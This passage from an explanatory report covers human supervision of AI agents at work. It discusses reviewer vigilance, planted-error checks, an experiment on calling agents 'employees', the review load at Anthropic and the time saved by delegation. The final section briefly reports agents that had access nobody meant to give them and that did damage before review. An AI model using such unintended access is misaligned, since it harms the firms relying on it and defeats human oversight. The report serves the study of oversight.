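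Lijo's model suggests that a better agent may not lead to better finished work, even with ideal reviewers. In the model, reviewers know the error rate and check for as long as it is worth their time. As errors become rarer, reviewers spend less time looking for them, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with a missed one takes ten hours. About 0.85% of the finished work then contains an error, whether the agent's error rate is 2% or 10%. The better agent saves time, but the quality of the finished work improves only once the agent's error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops being worthwhile. The exact result depends on how easy errors are to find, and nobody has yet tested it on people.

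### Which remedies have researchers tested?

If reviewers' attention is limited, asking them about fewer actions should leave more of it for the ones that matter. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though some went ahead without review. This benefit follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan says that a human study is still needed.

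Evidence is mixed on whether people catch more mistakes when they review fewer requests. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing compared with automating the confident cases alone. This supports sending people fewer requests when an AI system's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. In Yan's experiment, though, having a model review actions first cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, and people blocked no more overreach than those who got all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone. The result also suggests that people need a reason to refuse as well as fewer requests. A request could give them one by stating that the action goes beyond the task.

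Baum and colleagues also argue against relying on requests, on the philosophical ground that approving each action defeats the purpose of using an agent.

**Planted errors.** A firm can insert errors into an agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them, as an airport might test its screeners with a fake weapon. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors as a signal that a reviewer needs a break, different work or retraining. Yin and colleagues propose paying a bonus for each planted error caught. If 5% of items contain one, a $100 bonus is enough to justify a $5 check, however rare the agent's own errors are. The employer knows where the planted errors are, so it does not have to investigate every correction. But reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, or they could earn the bonus without looking for anything else.

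Yin and colleagues prove that this would work on the rational employees in their model. *EduPanel* shows that planted errors can measure how much reviewers miss, but not that they make people more careful. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI diagram-making tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. Planted errors might therefore make reviewers more wary, but these error rates are far higher than those at which checking becomes tedious, and the experiment measured whether people used the tool, not how well they checked its work. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees recalled that finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it", which is encouraging but only an anecdote.

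Planted errors also carry risks. The firm has to remove every one before anyone uses the work, or it could, for example, pay a fake invoice. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may end up using the results in appraisals.

**An independent second check.** Two people who each catch half of the errors will together catch 75% if their checks are independent, but fewer if they tend to miss the same errors, as two agents might. Showing the second person the first one's verdict makes the checks less independent, because people are more likely to agree with a judgement they have already seen.

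Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers directly by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and running the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. This is a much larger gain than Yang and colleagues found when they combined agents to review code. But Litvak did not count false alarms, so adding more systems could not lower the score, whereas a real reviewer would have to read every warning. The seven errors that no system caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An accounts department that uses several AI checkers might likewise fail to notice a missing credit note.

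None of these experiments tests whether a second person catches what the first missed in an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks and rotation between tasks, which the experiments don't test either. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. This should make reviewers less likely to be swayed by the agent's answer, but it takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

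**Easier checks.** Cachon argues that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. The inequality above shows why, since a lower *c* makes checking worthwhile at a lower error rate. If an agent highlights the line of the purchase order that each invoice price came from, a check that used to cost $5 might cost $1, and the reward needed at an error rate of 0.5% falls from $1,000 to $200. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment indirectly supports this, because people dealt much better with faults that the automatic checks had made visible. When a firm discovers a new kind of silent mistake, it can add an automatic check that will fail if the mistake happens again.

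## Should an agent be managed like an employee?

How closely people check an agent's work may also depend on what their employer calls it. Several management writers and software vendors recommend treating agents much like staff, with job descriptions, performance reviews and a manager. But researchers at Boston University and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) have found that some managers catch fewer mistakes when they believe an "AI employee" did the work.

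### The case for job descriptions and agent managers

In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), Fuller argues that companies are missing out on AI's value because they have not reorganised work around it. Giving each agent a defined role forces leaders to decide which tasks belong to people and which to machines. It also helps staff understand what the agent contributes. Fuller expects staff to accept an agent more readily if it takes over work that frustrates them.

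In the plan described by *The Enterprise's New Hire Is an AI Agent*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, each agent has a job description that sets out what it is responsible for, where its authority stops and when it must ask a person. The firm reviews the agent regularly, and measures reliability, timeliness and results for the whole process as well as accuracy. An agent that reads every invoice correctly would score well on accuracy even if it held so many back for missing paperwork that the firm paid its suppliers late. Each agent has a human supervisor and starts as an intern that must prove itself. Fuller also recommends naming agents, so that staff can talk about what each one does.

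In *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, Srinivasan and Wei (2026) propose a new job, the agent manager. They compare it to the product manager, a role that emerged as software became important to business. They propose the job because nobody may be clearly responsible when an agent makes a bad decision. According to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, responsibility could fall to the developer, the business unit, the IT department or the risk team. The agent manager would choose performance measures, check outputs for accuracy and bias, audit decisions against company policy and oversee retraining when quality slips. An agent owner has less to do, since an owner may leave daily supervision to somebody else.

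Vendors make similar arguments. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, warns in *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake* that firms create security risks and confusion when they install agents like ordinary software. It argues that no company would advertise for a generic employee to do "abstract business", so none should give an agent a task as vague as fixing the customer experience.

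Some firms already keep charts of their agents. Fortune (2026) describes one at the software company ClickUp that lists each agent's name, owner and running costs. The owner makes sure the agent works as intended, and the agent messages the owner when it needs information. The chart showed that one agent cost $9 per run. In *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like*, Stoller (2026) suggests that future charts could also show system access and spending authority.

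A manager can also treat an agent as a service provider, an approach that an August 2026 article in Fortune contrasts with treating it as an intern. The manager reviews an intern agent's work closely and coaches it on what the organisation considers important. With a service provider, the manager specifies the result, the standards, the limits and the cases to refer back, then leaves the agent some discretion over the rest. This is more like contracting an outside bookkeeper than employing a junior, and it may suit an agent better once its work is predictable.

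The evidence for all this advice is thin. PYMNTS presented the agent manager article as new research showing that productivity gains rise with strong oversight, but it reported no productivity measurements, and Harvard lists the article as opinion. Srinivasan and Wei draw on examples from Salesforce, which sells tools for managing agents. Much of the advice is still sensible, because a narrow task is easier to limit and check. But nobody has compared firms that appoint agent managers or hold performance reviews for agents with similar firms that don't.

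### Lattice's digital workers

In the best-known attempt to apply the employee model literally, Lattice, which makes human resources (HR) software, announced on 9 July 2024 that it would give "digital workers" official employee records. Franklin (2024), in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way*, promised that customers would be able to onboard and train them, set them goals and performance measures, and assign them a manager. An illustration showed one called Piper on an organisational chart. Three days later, after a wave of online criticism, Lattice said it would not pursue digital workers in its product any further (Fortune, 2024).

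Sarah Franklin, Lattice's chief executive, dropped the feature but still defended the reasoning behind it. In HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains 'big misunderstanding' over AI rollout* (2024), she said the aim had been to put a human in charge of each AI system and accountable for it. The chart would have shown AI in a different colour from staff. Franklin still thought HR departments should oversee AI, because they already know how to bring in newcomers, train them and manage their performance.

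Many critics asked whether Lattice was equating software with people. Their reaction shows that the label can provoke strong opposition, but Lattice withdrew the feature too quickly for anyone to learn whether employee records improve supervision.

### An experiment on the label

Wiles and colleagues tested how calling an AI agent an employee affects the people who check its work. Of the 1,261 HR and finance managers they surveyed, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. This group overlaps with the 23% mentioned earlier whose organisations list agents on a chart. One executive at a logistics company described an agent with a job description and performance targets as "technically an equivalent peer on your team".

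About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the results cover the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, which were job descriptions for HR managers and budgets for finance managers. Wiles and colleagues gave three groups the same documents but told one group that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, another that their AI employee ALEX-3 had written them, and the third that their human employee Alex had.

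Across all 813 managers, the "AI employee" label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Where agents were not on the chart, its effect on accuracy was close to zero. Where they were, the results looked quite different:

| Managers whose firms list agents on a chart | With the "AI tool" label | Change with the "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score for the review | 44% | Down 7 points, or 16% |
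| Share of planted errors caught | 37% | Down 7 points, or 19% |
| Asked for a further review when this could cost them | 50% | Up 22 points, or 44% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | Down 9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | Up 8 points |

These detailed figures come from a March 2026 draft that Wiles and colleagues marked as preliminary. They published a new version on 1 July with a slightly different title. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the new version still gives the 16% and 23% figures, and that the label still made little difference to most managers.

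Some accounts say 18% instead of 16%. The 16% refers to the accuracy score, known as F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A manager who flags ten passages in documents with 20 errors, and is right about seven, has a precision of 70%, a recall of 35% and an F1 score of about 47%. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors, which seems to mean recall alone. In the March draft, recall fell by 7.1 percentage points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%. A small difference in the analysis or in rounding would explain the gap between 18% and 19%.

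A bigger problem with these accounts is that they don't say the effect appeared only among managers whose firms had agents on an organisation chart. BCG's summary of the article by Kropp and colleagues attributes the 18% to a study of more than 1,200 managers without mentioning this limit. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also omits it. A reader of either would expect the label to affect any manager, but it had no measurable effect on most of them.

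Wiles explains the result by comparing AI to a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if everyone called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve did. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that staff at one organisation already discuss why an agent called Kevin made a mistake. Wiles also told Dunham that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. This could be why the label mattered only at firms with agents on their org charts, since managers elsewhere had no reason to take ALEX-3 seriously.

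### How far the result goes

The subgroup is small, with about 190 people, or roughly 60 per label, if 23% of the 813 managers had agents on their charts. The label's effect on accuracy was 8.4 points worse at these firms than at the others, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from less than 1 point to 16 points. The evidence that managers shifted responsibility to the AI is even weaker, reaching significance only at the lenient 10% level.

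Subgroup results can also mislead when researchers have many subgroups to choose from. If a label has no effect, testing ten separate subgroups at the usual 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Researchers can guard against this by naming the subgroup in advance. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for further review as outcomes, but mentions neither the comparison by organisational chart nor the assignment of responsibility. The full analysis plan is not public and may cover both. Wiles and colleagues offer a plausible reason for choosing this subgroup, and the results for accuracy, further review and responsibility fit together. But all three results come from the same people, so they are not independent confirmations.

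Firms that put agents on their organisation chart differ from other firms in many ways. In the survey, 31% of managers at these firms worked for organisations with more than 10,000 staff, compared with 17% of other managers, and a smaller share were executives. Wiles and colleagues checked daily AI use, large firm size and working in the technology industry, and none of these produced the same pattern. They did not report a similar check for seniority.

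The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels probably caused the drop in accuracy at these firms. But they did not randomly assign which firms had agents on their charts, so the experiment cannot show that putting agents on the chart made managers susceptible to the label. A firm that removed its agents from the chart might see no improvement.

The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. A sensible manager checks a new tool more carefully than one that has been in use for six months. The tool group also read that they had drafted the documents themselves with the tool, whereas ALEX-3 was described as a subordinate who had drafted them. Some of the effect may therefore come from length of service or authorship, and a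 firm could change those without changing what it calls the agent.

Asking for another review was usually the right decision under the experiment's rules. Managers gained three lottery tickets if they asked after catching fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they asked after catching more than half, and most had caught fewer than half. This suggests a kinder interpretation than those of Wiles, who told Dunham that managers who asked were "kicking it down the road", and the BCG co-author Matthew Kropp, who described it to Rogelberg as passing the buck. At firms with agents on the organisation chart, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers who made the right decision by about 17 percentage points. With the label, managers at these firms reviewed less accurately but were better at recognising when they needed help. Another review still takes up a colleague's time, and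 it achieves little if the colleague also assumes that somebody else has checked.

Managers at firms with charts missed most of the errors under either label. Out of 100 planted errors, they caught about 37 when they believed a tool had produced the drafts and about 30 when they believed ALEX-3 had. Calling the AI a tool might therefore help them catch about seven more, but about 63 would still get through. Even with the "AI employee" label, these managers assigned more responsibility to themselves (about 42%) than to the AI (about 27%), so feeling responsible was not enough to make them find the mistakes.

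The comparison with the human employee complicates the argument against the employee model, because the managers did not become less accurate when they believed a human subordinate had written the drafts. If they had treated ALEX-3 as they treated Alex, the "AI employee" label would have done no harm. Supporters of job descriptions and performance reviews could reply that the managers' mistake was to use the word "employee" without the supervision that normally goes with it. The experiment cannot settle this, because the managers had no job description or performance record for ALEX-3.

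Reviewing a fictional agent's documents for 20 minutes is also unlike supervising a real one for months. A manager who works with an agent every day learns where it fails, which could make the label irrelevant. Or months of hearing colleagues blame Kevin could make the manager feel even less responsible. A better test would follow reviewers at a firm that adds agents to the org chart in some departments before others, and compare how many planted errors they catch before and after the change.

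### Does the label help staff accept AI?

Leaders who call agents employees often hope the label will make the technology feel less foreign. Kropp and colleagues report that it did not meaningfully increase how many people intended to adopt AI. But about 90% of the managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt AI tools, which left little room for an increase. A more sceptical workforce might respond differently.

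The evidence that the label frightens staff is also mixed. According to Rogelberg, managers in the "AI employee" group were 7% more concerned that AI would replace their roles and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would deploy it. In the March draft, however, the label had no significant effect on worries about job security. In the survey, such worries and lower trust were more common among managers whose leaders present AI as an employee, but those managers were also more optimistic about AI and keener to adopt it. These are only correlations, and firms that call AI an employee may also be the ones that plan to replace people with it.

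Managers seem less comfortable with putting agents on the organisational chart than with supervising them. In the tool group, 58% said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but only 35% were comfortable with having agents on the chart.

### Keeping the methods without the label

Both sides want a named person to answer for each agent. Fuller's plan assigns every agent a human supervisor. Wiles and colleagues recommend an accountable human owner, minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes work, and further reviews that add to the manager's check instead of replacing it. Kropp told Rogelberg that he does not object to naming agents or putting them on the chart, as long as firms manage the change in people's behaviour. The two sides still disagree about whether a human-sounding name and a job title do any good.

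A firm can use most of the employee model without them. The table applies the model's main parts to the invoice agent described earlier, using invented details.

| Part of the employee model | A useful version for the invoice agent | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Job description | A list of its tasks, its limits and the cases it must hand over | Written limits that the accounting software does not enforce |
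| Internship | A trial on low-value invoices from a few suppliers | Treating the trial as valid after the vendor replaces the model |
| Performance review | A monthly test on old invoices with known answers, repeated after every change of model or instructions | An annual appraisal, or a score based on accuracy alone |
| Line manager | An agent owner who can change its instructions or switch it off | Letting the people who approve payments assume that the owner has checked them |
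| Place on the chart | A register of agents showing each one's owner, access and running costs | A title that makes the agent look responsible for its own mistakes |

A poor appraisal will not make an agent work harder, so a performance review is useful only if the person who reads it has the authority to change the agent's instructions, tools, permissions or model.

The wording that reviewers see is easy to change. The software could present a payment packet as a draft for the clerk to check and submit under their own name, rather than as the work of "Alex, accounts payable". Wiles told Dunham that she would read an email drafted by ChatGPT before sending it, because her name is at the bottom. Nobody has tested whether this wording keeps reviewers careful after hundreds of packets.

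A firm could run the test itself by giving one version to half of its reviewers and the other version to the rest, planting the same errors in both, and comparing how many each group catches. It would need about 700 planted errors in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the experiment, so a small accounts department might need months to get an answer.

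## How much agent work can one person supervise?

A firm can supervise only as much agent work as its people have attention for. The most detailed measurements come from Wilmers and colleagues' October 2026 study of Anthropic's staff, which combined usage logs, calendars, hiring records and surveys with 17 interviews. Anthropic has published only totals and averages, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results.

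### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to each employee hour, given earlier, is for the whole company. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary that explains how the study measured its figures, gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research departments. The count covers only sessions that an employee ran directly. It adds helper agents' hours together, so three agents that each work for an hour count as three hours. The ratio compares hours, not output, and it assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week, so it is too high if people work longer.

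Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, someone would need five sessions open to have one working at any moment. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, unlike an idle clerk, who still draws a wage, so the waiting matters mainly as a sign that people are the bottleneck.

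Faster agents do not remove the limit on how much one person can supervise. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention. Each cycle takes 25 minutes, so one person can keep five agents busy. If a new model does the same work in ten minutes, the cycle takes 15 minutes and the person can keep only three agents busy. In both cases the person handles 12 results an hour. To get more done, the firm has to shorten those five minutes or have the agent do more between checks.

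Anthropic calls the work of managing agents "meta-work", which includes writing their instructions, monitoring them and checking their output. According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the company's study, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. One Anthropic engineer wrote a performance review of a team of agents, and another set up an AI assistant to screen requests from the others.

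Some of this work exists because agents are bad at judging when to interrupt. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children who ask for help with equal urgency whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger. According to 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), agents kept asking one employee about company T-shirts and mugs after the employee had moved to other duties, because old documents still named that person.

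The 22% is a rough measure of how much supervising people do. An automatic classifier sorted 2,000 one-line chat summaries by whether they concerned managing agents or doing the work itself. The figure therefore counts chats, not hours, and leaves out time spent reading an agent's reports without replying. It varies by team, reaching 29% in infrastructure.

### How long would it take to read everything?

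Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read all the text their agents write. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The estimate assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so

hours of reading = tokens × 0.75 ÷ (250 × 60) = tokens ÷ 20,000

Hochstein gives the results for a week of agent use in four groups of departments. The last two columns of the table follow from those results.

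| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Words this implies | Share that ten hours of reading would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 2.4% |

A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers could not read everything even if they never slept.

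Supervisors don't need to read everything an agent writes. Much of the text is intermediate, such as notes on what the agent will try next or drafts it later replaces. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from inside and outside software companies, found that each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading that much would take nearly ten minutes, but a user who asked for a small fix may only need to see the changed lines.

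If only a tenth of the output matters, someone in finance could read that part in a little over four hours a week, which is manageable, but an engineer would still need 42 hours. Anthropic's engineers must therefore rely heavily on tests, samples and review by other agents, regardless of who must approve the code under the company's rules.

The estimate may also be too low. People can read ordinary prose at 250 words a minute, but a clerk who compares every price with a purchase order reads much more slowly. Because the figures are averages, a few very heavy users may account for much of the total.

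Experts have more agent work to check than novices, because they get more out of each instruction. In the Claude Code sessions, an instruction from a user whom the classifier rated an expert produced about 3,200 words, compared with 600 for a novice.

### When does delegation save time?

A manager can work out whether a task is worth delegating from three numbers. Suppose that the task takes *T* hours by hand, that reviewing the agent's result takes *r* hours, and that a share *p* of results is acceptable. A person redoes the rest from scratch. The average staff time per task is then

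*r* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

This is less than *T* when

*r* < *pT*

In the earlier example, the clerk's task took 60 minutes and four in five results were acceptable, so delegation saves time if the check takes less than 48 minutes. The invented cases below show how the answer depends on the task.

| Task | Time by hand (*T*) | Acceptable (*p*) | Break-even review time (*pT*) | Actual review time (*r*) | Average staff time when delegated |
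|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice packet | 10 min | 95% | 9.5 min | 3 min | 3.5 min |
| Customer letter | 20 min | 80% | 16 min | 5 min | 9 min |
| Small code fix | 10 min | 70% | 7 min | 8 min | 11 min |
| Unusual contract | 180 min | 40% | 72 min | 90 min | 198 min |

Delegating the code fix loses time because the fix is quick to do by hand. Writing the instruction also takes time, which a careful manager would add to *r*. One engineer in an earlier Anthropic study said they would probably not bother using Claude for a task that would take less than ten minutes.

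*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides real figures for the rule. OpenAI built this test from the work of professionals in 44 occupations and considered a similar arrangement, in which an expert tries the model, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result is unsatisfactory. The tasks took experts seven hours on average. Graders took more than an hour for each comparison and judged 47.6% of the best model's results to be at least as good as the human version. On these figures, the break-even review time is 3.3 hours. If *r* is one hour, the average staff time is about 4.7 hours, a saving of a third.

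This is only a rough guide. The graders compared at least two pieces of work, which takes longer than reading one. A result can also be worse than an expert's and still be good enough to use. The model was Claude Opus 4.1, and current models would do better. The test left out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge or on talking to colleagues, where *p* is probably lower.

In the arrangement Patwardhan and colleagues describe, the expert can ask for another attempt before giving up. The same rule applies to each attempt, but *p* should be lower the second time, because a task the agent has already failed is more likely to be one it cannot do. An expert who keeps asking for another attempt can easily spend longer than the task would have taken by hand.

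The rule also gives an upper limit on how much work one person can supervise. Compared with working by hand, the person gets through

*T* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *p*) × *T*)

times as many tasks. For the clerk's task, with a 20-minute check, that is 60 ÷ 32, or slightly less than two. Even if checking took no time at all, redoing one result in five would limit the gain to a factor of five. To do six people's work, the clerk could spend only ten minutes on each task, for example seven minutes of checking and an average of three minutes of rework, which would require 95% of the results to be acceptable. Better agents help a great deal here, but only if people can also check their work quickly.

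So far the reviewer has caught every unacceptable result, which the experiments described earlier give little reason to expect. If review catches a share *d* of them, and each one it misses later costs *L* hours to put right, the average time becomes

*r* + (1 − *p*) × (*dT* + (1 − *d*) × *L*)

With perfect review, the customer letter takes an average of nine minutes of staff time, compared with 20 if staff write it by hand. If the reviewer catches only half of the bad letters and each missed one leads to two hours of apologies and corrections, the average rises to 19 minutes. If a missed letter takes more than 130 minutes to deal with, writing every letter by hand would take less time. People also make mistakes in letters they write themselves, so a fair comparison would add the time spent dealing with those to the 20 minutes.

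Some delegated work would never have been done by hand, so there is no manual time to compare it with. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). They estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude, such as minor repairs and dashboards that were nice to have. Delegating these tasks saves no time, so they are worth doing only if the results justify the time and effort of checking them, which takes attention the same reviewers also need for other work.

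### What review and rework cost in practice

Few firms have measured *r*, but several recent studies show where the time goes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

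The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing with experience, and longer working weeks explained at most a fifth of the increase. But each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests to review. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment.

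Engineers did not have to reverse or repair a larger share of changes than before. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* describes a similar result at Anthropic, where agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed than code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and folder. These findings are evidence that much of the code did not need the attention it used to get.

They are weaker evidence that no faults went unnoticed. Engineers choose which code to write by hand and may keep the hardest parts for themselves, so hand-written code could need repair more often even if it is written more carefully. Counting reversals also leaves out faults that nobody notices, and people notice fewer when they read less of the code. He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound. The company they studied was unusually well suited to AI, with no limit on what its engineers could spend on it.

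Other measurements point to slower reviews. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Some of the added time may be spent waiting rather than reading. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) reports that developers spend a baseline of 10–15% of their time on code review. If reviewers had twice as many pull requests and each took 91% longer, review would take up 38–57% of their time. The two increases come from different companies, and no firm has reported both, but the calculation shows why a reviewer in that position might stop writing comments.

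Using an agent to review the code does not remove all of this work, because somebody has to decide which of its suggestions to follow. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of agents' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers.

Surveys provide more evidence about rework. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 67 people described what slowed them down when they used coding agents. About half (49%) mentioned wrong or poor output, including output that looked plausible, 18% mentioned checking it, and 24% mentioned problems unrelated to the model, such as logins and outages. Respondents could name more than one problem. Some said that prompting and reviewing could take more time than the agent saved. Even so, more technical users said agents had reduced their mental load (51%) than said agents had increased it (31%).

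The person who saves time is often not the one who does the checking, as with the "Claude grenades" described earlier. In the same survey, 55% of 299 respondents had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. A developer quoted in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) complained that colleagues were carelessly "creating work" for everyone else. Another developer found that, even with the extra effort, projects still took far less time than doing everything by hand. Both can be right, because *r* falls on one person and the saving in *T* goes to another. A firm that asks only the people who delegate will overestimate how much time it saves.

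Most of Anthropic's engineers reported saving time with Claude, but some spent much longer on tasks when they used it, mainly because they had to clean up its code or understand code they had not written. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They were using models from mid-2025, so the share they can delegate is probably higher now.

### Will firms still have people who can supervise?

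Today's reviewers learned to judge work by doing it themselves, often in junior jobs doing tasks that agents now take on. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately but may run short of reviewers some years later.

The share of juniors among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in mid-2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Juniors' share of hires outside the technical departments hardly changed. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes an April survey in which about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Managers also put more weight than before on autonomy and judgement, and relatively less on technical expertise.

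These are shares of a workforce that tripled in a year. Technical hiring grew, so the number of juniors hired fell less steeply than their share, if it fell at all, and would have held steady if technical hiring had tripled. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures to protect staff, such as moving them out of jobs at risk, don't directly help juniors it never hires. Hochstein calls the trend "both unsurprising and depressing", because an industry that hires no juniors will eventually run out of senior staff.

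The pattern is less clear in the wider economy. Businesses that Anthropic interviewed for *Working with AI* described few layoffs but less hiring. 爱范儿 reports that a Stanford study, updated in August 2026, found slower employment growth among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations more exposed to AI, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. The study alone cannot show that AI was the cause. TechInformed reports that Anthropic's economists found only tentative evidence of slower hiring in this age group and no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations. One of them, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact on the US labour market so far, according to Fortune (2026).

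Mitchell and colleagues warn that existing staff may also lose the skills they need. Anthropic's 2025 study calls this the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to write code alone. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed something clever but dangerous, as a talented junior might, and that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. Senior staff noticed that juniors asked them fewer questions, though one thought the juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

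Others in the study were not worried. One said lost skills could come back if needed. Another rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes programming will return to the way it was. Programmers have given up skills before, such as managing a computer's memory by hand, and most never missed them. But these are opinions from people who work for the company that makes the tool, and their answers were not anonymous.

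An experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026 provides firmer evidence. As 爱范儿 describes it, 52 developers who knew Python learned an unfamiliar library, half with AI help and half without. On a test straight afterwards, the AI group averaged about 50% and the others about 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group finished the learning task about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

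People who asked the AI to explain its code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, did better than those who handed over the task and then had the AI fix whatever went wrong. But people chose their own approach, so the difference may arise because more curious or capable people asked more questions. The experiment tested people immediately after a short exercise, so it cannot show how two years of work with agents would affect a junior employee.

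Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions offers some evidence against the worry, or at least narrows it. Novices' sessions reached verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for everyone rated intermediate or better. Most of the benefit therefore came from a working knowledge of the subject. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. An accountant who knows the reconciliation rules and notices that a script mishandles the month-end can direct an agent well without knowing Python.

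If this is right, a finance department can let its staff forget how to write spreadsheet formulas, but not how to tell whether the accounts make sense. However, the evidence has a gap where supervision is hardest, in catching errors that produce no warning. Passing tests and a satisfied user count as success, and a user who misses such an error will be satisfied too. The classifier also judged expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

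Firms can keep some hands-on practice in the job. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task themselves to stay sharp, even when they know Claude could do it. Anthropic is also paying for Claude Corps, a programme intended to train 1,000 early-career people and place them with American non-profits for a year, with mentors and about five hours of study a week. The programme does not replace junior jobs at Anthropic, and it is too new to tell whether it produces good reviewers.

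Juniors can practise without giving up much of the time that delegation saves. In the example of the customer letters, delegation saves 11 minutes per letter if review is perfect. If a department sends 200 letters a month and a junior writes 20 of them without the agent, the department loses less than four hours of that saving, or somewhat more if the junior is slow. The department can also use those 20 letters to measure how long the work takes without an agent and how often people get it wrong. It needs to know both before it can judge whether delegation is worthwhile.

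## Where has supervision broken down?

Overloaded reviewers explain only some of the publicly known failures. In several of the best-documented incidents, an agent had access that nobody had meant to give it, or did the damage before anyone could review its actions. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from people with their own interests to defend, such as customers who lost data and the companies that sold them the software.

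### PocketOS's database

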